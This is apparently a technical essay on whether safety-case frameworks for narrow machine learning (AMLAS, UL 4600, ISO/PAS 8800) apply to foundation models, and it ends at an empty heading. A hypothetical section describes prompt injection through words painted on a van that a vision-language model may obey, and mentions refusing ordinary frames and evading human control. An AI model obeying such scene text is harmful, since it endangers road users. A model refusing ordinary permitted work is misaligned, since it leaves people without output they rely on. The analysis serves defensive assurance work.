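# Do Stage-by-Stage Assurance Frameworks Built for Narrow Machine Learning Transfer to Foundation Models?

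## Safety cases, narrow models and foundation models

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms in Britain have written safety cases for decades, and carmakers now write them too. Safety engineers have since extended the practice to components that learn from data, using methods that attach part of the argument to each stage of a model's development: requirements, data, training, testing and installation. These methods were developed for narrow models, which do one defined task such as recognising road signs. The developer of a foundation model instead trains it on a broad mass of text or images before anyone has decided what it will be used for, and other organisations then use it for many tasks. Whether a stage-by-stage argument still works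 for such a model depends on what evidence a safety case needs and what each kind of training can provide.

### The safety case

Kelly (2003) holds in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that a safety case must present a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Because absolute safety is unattainable, the argument is made relative to an agreed level of tolerable risk. Kelly holds that safety cannot be argued without a context, even for a house brick. Kelly also distinguishes the case from its documentation. A firm can have a document called the Safety Case and still have no case if no reasoning connects its hundreds of pages of analysis to a safety objective.

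Accidents drove the early adoption of safety cases. In a review of six industries, *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) recount how the Windscale fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, revised in 1965, which introduced licensing and required safety cases as part of it. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. The public inquiry made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that operators submit a safety case for each installation, as Thompson and Taylor (2018) note in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*. On the railways, the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988 changed how operators assessed risk, and safety case regulations followed in 1994 as the government privatised the network. The car industry adopted safety cases later, because electronics and software were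 growing more complex, through the functional safety standard ISO 26262. In aviation, air traffic services write safety cases, but aircraft certification does not require them, and aircraft still have an extremely low accident rate.

In all these industries, safety cases shift responsibility to the operator. The regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that the system meets it, whereas under prescriptive rules the operator shows that it followed the regulator's instructions. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, point out that prescriptive standards are based on past experience and quickly become outdated when technology changes fast, which partly explains why people turned to safety cases when AI arrived.

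Sujan and Habli found no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve outcomes. The catastrophes that safety cases are meant to prevent are too rare for useful statistics, and practice varies so much that it is hard to say what a study would be measuring. Safety cases have also failed in practice. After a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, an independent review criticised a safety case culture of box-ticking. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work at the University of York, where much of the method originated, call the evidence base poor and warn of a crisis of legitimacy. Engineers trust safety cases mostly because explicit reasoning seems better than implicit reasoning. That is a sensible reason, but it doesn't provide a measured success rate that could be applied to a new technology.

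### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from one large claim and breaks it into smaller ones until a test result or an analysis can support each one directly. The argument is the reasoning that connects these levels. It explains what the evidence is for, and without evidence it is only an assertion. The consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Arguments-Evidence, and the University of York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) in the early 1990s. Both notations show this structure as a diagram and draw on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on informal logic.

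The Safety-Critical Systems Club maintains the definition of GSN, and its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) gives the symbols. A rectangle holds a goal, which is a claim. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how smaller goals together support a larger one. A circle holds a solution, which is a reference to an item of evidence. Other shapes hold context, justifications and assumptions, and the standard defines an assumption as a statement that the writer deliberately leaves unsubstantiated. Arrows may not form a loop, so no claim can end up supporting itself.

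Kelly gives a small example, the control system of an industrial press. The top goal is the claim that the control system's logic is free of faults. Below it are two strategies, arguing that the system satisfies all its safety requirements and arguing that its software avoids every identified hazard. These strategies break the top goal into five smaller goals. One is the claim that the press can close unintentionally after its point of no return only if a component fails. Two circles support that goal, one pointing to a fault tree (a diagram of which failures must combine to cause the event) and one to the results of tests aimed at the hazard.

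The second strategy depends on a complete list of hazards. In a similar fragment, the SCSC standard attaches the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified" to a strategy of eliminating all hazards. A competent team can defend that assumption for a press, but diagramming the argument does not show that the assumption is true.

### Training a narrow model

Supervised learning, the usual way to make a narrow model, uses examples labelled with the right answers. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain it with a road-sign detector for a self-driving car. The developer collects a training set of *n* pairs, (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where each *x* is an image and each *y* is its label. Some unknown function *f* maps images to correct labels, and training searches for a function *h* that approximates *f*. Training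 adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how far *h*'s outputs are from the labels. One high-definition video frame contains more than six million values, and nobody can write by hand the rule that maps them to "stop sign", so developers train a model to learn it.

*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) surveys the machine learning lifecycle and divides it into four stages. In data management, engineers collect, clean and label samples, and set some aside for verification. In model learning, they choose a type of model, build the loss function and train the model. In model verification, a team tests the trained model on the verification set to see how well it handles new inputs, and sometimes also proves formal properties of the model. In deployment, engineers integrate the model into the larger system, monitor it and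 update it. If verification gives a bad result, the team returns to an earlier stage.

The survey lists desiderata for every stage, which are the properties the stage's output should have to support an assurance argument. Data should be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Relevant data match the intended domain, so a set of German road signs would not be relevant for a car meant for British roads. Complete data cover that domain well, balanced data represent classes and features evenly, and accurate data have high-quality measurements and labels.

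The survey defines coverage more precisely using four sets of inputs. *I* contains everything the model can accept, such as every possible greyscale image of 256 by 256 pixels. *O*, a subset of *I*, contains the inputs the model may receive in its intended operation, including images taken with a fly on the camera lens. *F* contains the inputs it can receive when another part of the system has failed, such as images taken through a cracked lens. *A* contains the inputs an attacker might send. Ashmore and colleagues listed measuring completeness over *O* as an open problem, so this part of the argument was already weak for narrow models.

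This is why engineers treat the data set as the specification. In ordinary software, a written specification tells the programmer what the code must do, and a reviewer checks the code against it. A learned detector has no written specification at the level of pixels. Instead, as Ashmore and colleagues put it, the data "encode the requirements". If the set has no images of signs under snow, the specification doesn't cover snow. A reviewer can check the set for night, rain and faded paint, much as they would check a document, but only because someone has already defined the domain.

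### Training a foundation model

The Center for Research on Foundation Models at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for models that learn from broad data, generally through self-supervision at large scale, and that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. The centre chose the word "foundation" to convey that these models are central but incomplete.

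Pretraining comes first. For a language model, the developer gathers a very large body of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position *t* the model sees the tokens so far and gives a probability to every possible next one. Training lowers the loss

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

which is small when the model gave high probability to the token that really followed. Self-supervision means that the text supplies its own labels. The pairs of supervised learning are still there in a sense, but *y* is simply the next token and no person had to write it.

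Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, either to fit the model to a task or to change its general behaviour, for example so that it follows instructions. According to *Foundation models in brief* (2022), limited labelled data can be enough, and the same models can also perform some tasks through prompting, with no change to their parameters. *Computer Audition* (2024) describes a prompt as, in general, a prefix that states the required task. An engineer who types "list the defects mentioned in this inspection report" has made a defect extractor without a training set. In tool use, software around the model treats some of its output as commands, runs a search or a program, and feeds the result back as new input. The model can then change files or send messages.

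Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. The end of pretraining is therefore a poor time to determine what a model can do.

Assurance work already deals with reused pretrained models. Vision engineers have long fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large public image collection. *Computer Audition* counts widely reused networks of this sort as foundation models, and the lifecycle of Ashmore and colleagues includes the practice as transfer learning. But a sign detector built this way is still trained on its own labelled images with its own loss function. The newer models are harder to assure for three reasons.

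Developers do not choose pretraining data to meet a single requirement. The relevance test that excludes German road signs compares data with an intended domain, which a general collection of web text does not have. Reviewers can still check the collection for errors, poisoned entries or missing languages, but they cannot treat it as the specification of a sign detector or any other particular system.

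Nobody derived a foundation model's training objective from a hazard either. An engineer who judges a missed stop sign worse than a false alarm can weight a narrow model's loss accordingly. But the next-token loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that followed, so an improbable word in a recipe adds as much loss as an equally improbable digit in a drug dose.

Developers find out what a foundation model can do after they have trained it. The Stanford centre wrote of new capabilities that emerge with scale. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The maker of a sign detector does not face that question, because the detector can only output boxes and labels. Hazard analysis ordinarily comes before design,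 but for a foundation model part of it has to wait until the model has been trained.

### Bounded use and general release

How much these facts weaken a safety argument depends on where the model is deployed. In bounded use, a foundation model does a defined job inside a system with a stated operating domain. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, mention a large language model fine-tuned to calculate voyage plans for autonomous vessels. The integrator, the organisation that builds the system around the model and is responsible for its safety, can name the hazards (grounding, collision and running out of fuel). It can also specify the waters and the type of ship, and have conventional software check each plan against a chart before the vessel follows it. The safety argument then has a defined context again, although the pretraining data remain just as unspecific.

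A provider that releases a model for general use does not list its uses in advance. A public chat assistant such as ChatGPT drafts letters for one person, explains a prescription to another and writes code for a third. In the survey's terms, *O* grows to cover most of *I*, and no team could confidently sign off on the assumption that all credible hazards have been identified.

Engineers have tried before to assure a part without knowing its use. ISO 26262 allows for this and calls such a part a "safety element out of context". McDermid or a co-author advised on one example, a flat electric motor for cars. The analysis had to cover cars with a motor at every wheel, cars with one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, and cars with rear drive only, which made it more complex than analysing one actual design. Foundation models have an unlisted range of uses, so covering them will be much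 harder than covering a few motor layouts.

McDermid and colleagues make a related distinction between "downstream" safety, which assesses a system in its context of use, and "upstream" safety, which concerns the model's own capabilities, such as whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. Their distinction is between kinds of safety work, whereas bounded use and general release are situations a model can be in. A single model can be in both at once, for example when it answers the public on a website and also plans voyages on a ship.

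### How the question arose

In 2019, Ashmore and colleagues intended their four stages to apply to supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. In 2021, researchers at York developed the stage-by-stage idea into AMLAS, a method for building the safety case of a single machine-learning component. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, cover related topics. Large language models were in wide use by the time Paterson and colleagues published AMLAS as a journal article, but they explain in a footnote that their work is mainly about traditional components such as image classifiers. They do not claim that the method transfers to large language models.

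Starting in 2024, a different group of researchers, concerned with catastrophic harm from the most capable general models, proposed frontier safety cases, citing the use of safety cases in British industry as precedent. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that this work mostly argues from tests on a finished model at the point of deployment, while the older industries follow a system from the start of development to decommissioning. On their account, an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the process, with testing as one step among many. They describe the tradition fairly, but it is less clear whether a provider of foundation models could meet their objection. The provider would need evidence from pretraining that bears on a particular hazard, and pretraining usually happens before anyone has written that hazard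 down.

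## How AMLAS, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 work

All three frameworks lead to a safety case, but they differ in scope. AMLAS covers a single machine-learning component, such as the part of a car that finds road signs in an image. UL 4600 covers a whole product that operates without human supervision, such as a driverless truck. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI elements of a production road vehicle and extends two older automotive standards.

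### AMLAS

AMLAS stands for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of assuring a machine learning component into six stages and 17 activities. In each stage, a team uses certain documents to produce new ones, and every document is labelled by letter. In the later version by Paterson and colleagues, the labels run from A to JJ, giving 36 artefacts. The team then completes a safety argument pattern for the stage, which is a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) with blanks for project details. The six completed diagrams together form the component's safety case. Teams do this work alongside development and return to earlier stages when test results are poor.

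**Scoping.** The team starts with the safety requirements for the whole system, descriptions of the system and its environment, and a description of the component's role. From these it works out what the component must do to be safe, without yet mentioning any machine-learning technique. For the road-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues begin with the number of stop signs a car may acceptably miss per 1,000 miles, perhaps judged against a careful human driver. Dividing by the number of stop signs on those 1,000 miles gives the acceptable probability of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so engineers use the frame rate, the car's maximum speed and its worst-case braking to decide how often, and from how far away, the detector must find it. Three requirements result:

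- SR1: the detector finds any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- SR2: in each frame, the probability of reporting a stop sign where there is none is below 1%.
- SR3: the detector places stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These numbers only make sense for a particular car. At 10 frames a second, a detector that barely met SR2 could report a sign that isn't there about every ten seconds, so the car's decision software would have to wait for matching detections in several frames before braking. The scoping argument also includes an explicit assumption that the system safety process identified the right requirements, and the evidence for this belongs in the whole vehicle's safety case.

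**Requirements.** The team next translates the component's requirements into measurable conditions on the model's outputs, and checks the translation through expert review or simulation. It needs at least one condition on performance and one on robustness. The example's performance condition is a mean average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of reported signs that are real, recall is the share of real signs that the detector reports, and average precision summarises precision across the levels of recall. A detection counts as correct only if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough, which engineers measure as

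IoU = (area where the boxes overlap) / (total area the two boxes cover).

The robustness condition requires the 0.90 score to hold as conditions vary. The team lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare angle, and three each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations.

One step of this translation has the implication backwards. Paterson and colleagues propose to justify the threshold by showing that any box that fails the overlap limit also fails the 1.2-metre limit, but this would only show that the overlap limit is no stricter than necessary. The safety argument requires the converse, that every box that passes the overlap limit is also within 1.2 metres.

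**Data.** The team derives data requirements from the model requirements and writes a report justifying them. The example uses the four properties from the survey by Ashmore and colleagues. For relevance, images must be representative of those from the car's own camera and show only signs found on UK roads. For accuracy, each labelled box must contain the entire sign, even if something partly hides it. For balance, the data must include equal numbers of every sign in the Highway Code, and for completeness, samples of each viable combination of conditions.

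The team then builds three data sets: development data for training, internal test data for comparing candidate models, and verification data, which it keeps away from the developers. It logs how it generated the data and validates them. The example's images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that don't appear on UK roads. It adds synthetic images because too few of the originals show heavy rain. It meets the balance requirement partly by merging rare wildlife warnings into a single class.

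**Learning.** The developers train candidate models and record their decisions in a development log. Paterson and colleagues choose YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from a network that an autonomous truck had already used. They justify this transfer learning by the similarity of the two driving scenes, but do not trace the truck network's training data. The team picks the model with the best trade-off between missed signs and false alarms from the candidates that pass the internal tests. The stage produces the model, the log and the internal test results.

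**Verification.** A separate team tests the chosen model on the verification data. This set does not have to be balanced, and it should over-represent difficult but realistic cases, such as fog combined with low light and a partly hidden sign. Where possible, the team adds mathematical proof. A tool called DeepCert represents fog as a distortion of size ε and can prove that no distortion smaller than ε makes the model misclassify any image in the set. The proof covers only those images. In the paper's illustration, the score falls below 0.90 once ε exceeds 0.5, so someone still has to argue that real fog on the car's route corresponds to an ε below 0.5. The test results and a justification of the verification data go into the safety case.

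**Deployment.** The team records its assumptions about the hardware, software and expected inputs, checks the real platform against them, and tests the component inside the system. In the example, the car's computer needs a lightweight software library that stores the model's weights at lower precision, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. After release, online monitoring compares the component's performance with its requirements while it runs, and offline monitoring looks for changes that make the requirements out of date. Paterson and colleagues cite a prostate cancer tool that revealed a new hazard in clinical use, when a correct positive result came with an under-annotated map of the tissue. The team then returned to its hazard analysis.

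Hawkins and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for offline supervised learning, in which training ends before the model is used. They expected that other kinds of machine learning might also benefit, especially from the guidance on requirements and data. Another group later applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) to recommend fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that scoping and requirements were a significant challenge there, and that clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to define unsafe treatment together. AMLAS can therefore be used beyond image classifiers, at least where experts can define an unsafe output.

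Paterson and colleagues exclude generative models in a footnote without giving a reason, so the footnote limits the paper's scope but is not evidence that the method fails on such models. For future work, they plan larger real-world deployments, practical tools and continuous assurance throughout a system's life. They also intend to extend AMLAS to reinforcement learning, unsupervised tasks, graph neural networks (which process data arranged as networks) and neurosymbolic reasoning (which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules), but they do not list generative models.

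### SMIRK, a complete narrow case

The stop-sign example leaves out much of the evidence, but *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case with its code and data. Borg and colleagues believed it was the first comprehensive use of AMLAS by anyone other than its creators. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. When radar detects an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLO model looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. An anomaly detector then rejects objects that do not resemble the training data, and simple rules reject implausible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes if the detection passes both checks.

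The operating domain is deliberately small. It covers a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Borg and colleagues still produced a large safety case, containing all 34 artefacts in the 2021 version of AMLAS. These include requirements, data sets, logs, test results and the blank and completed argument patterns. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the system requirements and the data specification.

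Borg and colleagues used scripts to generate 185 gigabytes of data from 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with basic shapes such as cones and cubes. They used different figures for training, internal testing and verification, so the child and the construction worker did not appear until the final test.

On the verification data, the detector alone produced 330 false positives in 158,066 images at distances up to 80 metres, or 0.21%, about twice the permitted 0.1%. Adding the anomaly detector reduced these to 23, or 0.015%. But the anomaly detector also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, missed pedestrians rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18% to 3.2% of images. The combined system still passed because the limit for missed pedestrians was 7%. Whether it is acceptable to miss more pedestrians in order to reduce false positives depends on limits that the team had set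 earlier.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK braked at the first possible frame in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, but two still ended in a collision. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second, and the car hardly slowed before impact. Neither collision violated the system safety requirement, which was to start braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian was imminent. The team could trace its evidence to that requirement, but this could not show that the requirement was strong enough.

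Borg and colleagues found it particularly hard to provide negative examples, the images that should not trigger braking. A simulator contains only what somebody puts in it, so the synthetic images had very little variety in objects other than pedestrians. The team left open how to write requirements for negative examples in synthetic data. The metrics also caused confusion, because a correctly spotted pedestrian counts as a false positive if the predicted box is badly placed. Choosing a score for selecting the best model involved safety trade-offs, and the team settled on a simple one that people could interpret. The anomaly detector was unreliable at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away.

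Some of the problems were organisational and unrelated to machine learning. Industry partners were reluctant to put their names on anything that might suggest liability, and the team largely removed the record of who had contributed what. No partner would host the data long term until AI Sweden, a national non-profit, agreed to. These problems affected the safety case as well as the project, because a safety case relies on people being able to inspect its artefacts later.

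### UL 4600

SMIRK assists a human driver, so UL 4600 would not apply to it. The third and most recent edition of UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers vehicles that operate without human supervision and without expecting a person to intervene in normal driving. UL Standards & Engagement, the publisher, announced in *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) that this edition adds autonomous trucks to the standard's scope.

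UL describes UL 4600 as a list of topics that a safety case must address. The topics include risk analysis, safety-relevant parts of the design process, testing, tool qualification, data integrity, interaction with people other than drivers, and the product's life cycle. Companies choose their own development process and technology. The standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass/fail criteria for safety. Companies may also follow ISO 26262 and similar standards, but UL does not require it.

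Much of the practical guidance consists of prompts, or points for a design team to consider. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), contained extensive prompt lists for light road vehicles. UL does not regard the lists as exhaustive and expects teams to add whatever their own product and operating domain need. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

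UL states that the standard covers validation of any function based on machine learning, as well as the reliability of the hardware and software that machine learning needs. It does not prescribe a design process, so a manufacturer could use AMLAS for the learned components but does not have to present its evidence in AMLAS's six stages. For the same reason, a company could put a foundation model in a driverless truck and stay within the standard's scope, but it would have to decide what evidence could support its claims about that model.

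A safety case for a fleet of vehicles answers thousands of questions, such as what happens if mud covers a sensor (an example from UL Standards & Engagement). Each answer describes how the systems respond, which tests, simulations or field data support this, and what risk remains. The BUILD America 250 Act, if passed, would require manufacturers of automated commercial trucks that operate across US state lines to produce a safety case arguing that each vehicle is at least as safe as one without the automation. UL Standards & Engagement presents UL 4600 as a way to meet that requirement. Gatik, which makes autonomous deliveries for companies including Walmart and Kroger, already uses UL 4600 as the foundation of its safety case framework. This shows that companies can work with the standard, but not that using it reduces accidents.

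### ISO/PAS 8800

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, adapts and extends two standards for AI. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a hardware failure or a software bug. ISO 21448 deals with functional insufficiencies, where a system behaves dangerously without malfunctioning. A detector that misses a stop sign in fog would often be an ISO 21448 problem. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance. As with AMLAS, hazard analysis takes place at the vehicle level, and engineers bring the results into the process.

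ISO/PAS 8800 provides a reference AI safety lifecycle covering requirements, design, data, verification and validation, safety analysis and operation. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, follows much of this lifecycle, again using a road-sign detector as the example.

For the requirements, engineers define the input space in two ways. The semantic definition describes the roads, weather and signs the vehicle may meet, and the syntactic definition describes the data format, such as image size and resolution. Engineers must then trace every refined AI safety requirement to its origin, which can be a safety requirement allocated to the AI system, an assumption, a critical scenario, or a possible cause of an insufficiency. If the AI system meets a requirement in only part of the input space,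 they report this to the team responsible for the surrounding system, which can then add other protection. They must also justify that the chosen AI technology can meet the requirements.

The data clause calls for a dataset lifecycle, from gathering to maintenance. Engineers analyse the dataset for gaps that could cause the system to violate a safety requirement, and they trace each dataset requirement to the AI safety requirements. AMLAS makes the same link between model requirements and data, but the data clause adds an explicit safety analysis of the dataset.

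For verification, engineers test the AI components separately where they can, then test the integrated system. Every component test needs pass/fail criteria. Engineers must show that the system meets its requirements and also provide "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality and properties". This confidence would be much harder to provide for a general-purpose model than for a sign detector, because the general-purpose model has many abilities that the vehicle's designers never requested.

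The operation clause covers collecting field data, preventing misuse and periodically re-evaluating the assurance argument. It also covers retraining the model, then validating and approving it again before it returns to the road. Hawkins's use case has no section on operation, so it does not show how a manufacturer would do this.

The use case is mostly the same as in AMLAS, with nearly the same requirements, and the developers again start from the truck's network. Hawkins gives more detail on the data, which consist of about 52,000 German images in 43 classes of sign, with 20% of each class set aside for internal testing. The selected model keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5. The close fit between the two methods is not independent support for either, because Hawkins is the first author of the 2021 AMLAS guidance, and Paterson and colleagues list a draft of ISO/PAS 8800 among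 the guidance that AMLAS supported.

The developers use generative AI to create extra images of rain and glare, so a generative model now serves as a data tool in the safety case for a narrow model. The only check Hawkins describes is that the developers review random samples of these images for relevance and accuracy. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in development tools, but according to ISO the standard gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI.

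According to its scope statement, ISO/PAS 8800 is not restricted to particular AI methods, so it would cover a foundation model doing a safety-related job in a car. Engineers would have to adapt general principles to the model, however, because the document concentrates on the principles of "established and well-understood classes of ML" and does not detail any specific method, even deep neural networks. Its requirements clause has a section on deriving requirements for supervised learning.

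If the model ran on a provider's servers, ISO/PAS 8800 would cover the vehicle's interactions with it but not its development. A carmaker could then follow the document without obtaining any evidence about how the provider trained the model. ISO does suggest using the document as a reference for AI elements outside the vehicle that have no safety guidance of their own.

ISO plans to revise the specification and is preparing a series of full International Standards. On 7 October 2026 it registered *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, which will define terms and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which will set out general requirements and the AI safety lifecycle. Part 2 will apply to any AI technology, and later parts will add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Work began in June 2026 on two technical reports, one on ISO's automotive use cases for the current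 specification and one called *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The scopes of Parts 1 and 2 do not mention foundation models, but a later part could cover them.

| | AMLAS | UL 4600 | ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is assured** | One machine-learning component | A whole autonomous product | AI elements of a production road vehicle |
| **Are stages fixed?** | Yes, six stages with feedback between them | No, the topics are fixed and the process is open | There is a reference lifecycle with repeated refinement |
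| **Evidence required** | 36 artefacts (34 in the 2021 version), including an argument for each stage | Arguments and evidence on the required topics, with no set pass mark | Work products for each phase and an assurance argument |
| **Pretrained models** | The worked example reuses a truck's network; a footnote sets generative models aside | UL's scope and summary do not mention them | ISO's scope does not mention them; Hawkins's example reuses a truck's network |

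## From system hazards to model requirements

The first two stages of AMLAS turn a vehicle-level hazard into testable numerical requirements, and all the later stages depend on those requirements.

### From a pedestrian to five pixels

Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the derivation with a driverless car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The vehicle's safety analysis requires the object detector to identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. A human observer could follow that instruction, but nobody can test a neural network against it in this form.

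The team therefore translates it into conditions on the model's output. The component must locate the target feature within 5 pixels of its actual position in each frame, and it must identify any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Robustness conditions require the same performance in the lighting the car will encounter and for people in any pose.

Both numbers need more work than the example gives them. For a simple camera,

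sideways error in metres = pixel error × distance in metres / focal length in pixels,

so with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 5-pixel error means 25 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres and 5 centimetres at 10 metres. The team would have to show that 25 centimetres is precise enough to tell someone on the kerb from someone on the crossing. The accuracy figure has a worse problem. If accuracy has its usual meaning, the share of all answers that are right, and only 5% of frames contain a person, then a detector that never reports anybody scores 0.95 and passes. A separate limit on missed people would fix this. Hawkins and colleagues do warn against relying on a single measure, and they point out that errors differ in weight, since reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30.

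The "semantic gap" is the difference between what people implicitly intend a component to do and the explicit requirements engineers develop and test it against. The gap is wide because the component takes over perception and decisions from an accountable human. A driver knows without being told that a child may run out from behind an ice-cream van, but engineers have to write that kind of knowledge down. Hawkins and colleagues think it is very hard to formalise a credible set of requirements for an open environment, and even harder to formalise a complete one. *Safe AI* (2022) adds that semantic gaps lead to inadequate acceptance criteria and reduce confidence that a safety case reflects the system's real safety.

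### A vision-language model as the sign detector

Suppose a carmaker replaces the road-sign detector with a general-purpose vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. The car sends the model each camera frame with a fixed prompt asking for the position of every stop sign.

The component's three safety requirements limit missed signs, false alarms and position errors. They don't change, because an AMLAS team writes them before choosing any technology.

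The measurable conditions need some changes. Mean average precision ranks detections by confidence, and a model that answers in text may not supply a usable confidence score. The team could instead set separate limits on missed signs and false alarms, which would follow the safety requirements more directly. The list of rain, fog and glare levels can stay the same. Speed may be a problem, because at 10 frames a second the model has a tenth of a second for each answer. Hawkins and colleagues leave such real-time targets to tests of the integrated component, since the targets depend on the hardware as well as the model.

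The semantic gap concerns what the team can write down and check, so a general-purpose model doesn't narrow it just by having broader abilities. Paterson and colleagues describe the biggest challenge in this work as replacing human decision-making, which draws on general intelligence, with a component that has specific capabilities. A vision-language model has much broader abilities than a sign detector, and it may already disregard a stop sign printed on a T-shirt without being told to. But the team can't claim to have verified this until somebody thinks of the case. *Safe AI* attributes the gap partly to complex and unpredictable inputs, whichever AI technique engineers use.

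The model also brings behaviour that the old detector could not show. The team would need requirements such as these, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

- Writing in the scene does not raise the share of missed stop signs above 5% of frames within 80 metres.
- The model returns a readable list of signs, and not a refusal or a comment, in at least 99.9% of frames.
- The component sends the rest of the car nothing except sign positions and labels.

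The requirement about writing is the hardest to test because a team cannot list every sentence that someone might put in a scene, as it can list four levels of rain. For example, someone could paint "there are no stop signs here" on the back of a van. The old detector would process this only as a pattern of pixels, but a vision-language model may read the sentence and act on it. That would cause a missed sign, so the requirement traces back to a hazard. Hawkins and colleagues also accept security requirements as safety requirements when they affect how safe the output is. The model also cannot ignore all writing, because a stop sign is itself a written instruction. It has to report the sign as an object without ever treating words in the scene as instructions for its own task.

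A model can create a hazard by refusing a request it should answer or by complying with an unsafe one. A provider may have trained its model to decline some requests, and if the model declined to describe a frame that showed an injured person, the car would get no detections from that frame. Refusing unsafe requests is only a requirement if people can make requests, and nobody in the car can change a fixed prompt. If the carmaker lets the same model answer passengers by voice, someone may ask it to skip the next stop sign, so the team has to define which requests are unsafe and test that the model refuses them. Using separate components for detection and for answering passengers would avoid much of this work.

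Ordinary software can enforce the limit on outputs by discarding any answer that isn't a valid list of signs, and the carmaker can leave the model unconnected to anything else. AMLAS lets a team demand less of the learned component where other parts of the system provide protection. But the filter doesn't catch wrong answers in a valid format, so it would pass on an empty list caused by the painted van.

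The AMLAS argument can keep its form, because its requirements pattern has an open branch for types of requirement other than performance and robustness, and the new requirements could go there. It is much harder to know whether the list of requirements is complete.

### Behaviour that nobody has looked for

In AMLAS, Hawkins and colleagues define emergent behaviour as potential behaviour of the component that nobody could identify at the system level. If such behaviour may contribute to a hazard, the team must derive safety requirements to ensure that the behaviour does not arise. AMLAS also requires a detailed safety analysis of the model's outputs, and the team reports any new failure modes to the people responsible for system safety.

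This works for a conventional detector, which can miss a sign, report one that isn't there, or get a sign's location or label wrong. An analyst can go through that list of failures in an afternoon, but there is no comparable list for a model that answers in free text.

The rule takes effect only once someone has identified the behaviour. It does not exclude undiscovered capabilities, but it gives the team no method of searching for them and no criterion for when to stop. A team that never thought of painted vans could follow the rule and still have no requirement about writing in the scene.

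A foundation model has the advantage of existing before the integrator writes any requirements, so the team can experiment with it during the requirements stage, whereas a team that trains its own detector has to wait for a model to examine. But an integrator that cannot retrain a supplied model may be unable to ensure that a behaviour "does not arise", and may only be able to stop it from doing harm.

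In bounded use, stopping the harm is often enough. A model may have an undiscovered ability to write malware, but it can't output any from a component that can only return sign positions. The team can then limit its search to behaviour that could make the list of signs wrong, missing or late. That search is still large, but far smaller than a search for everything the model can do.

### Failure analysis of an end-to-end driving model

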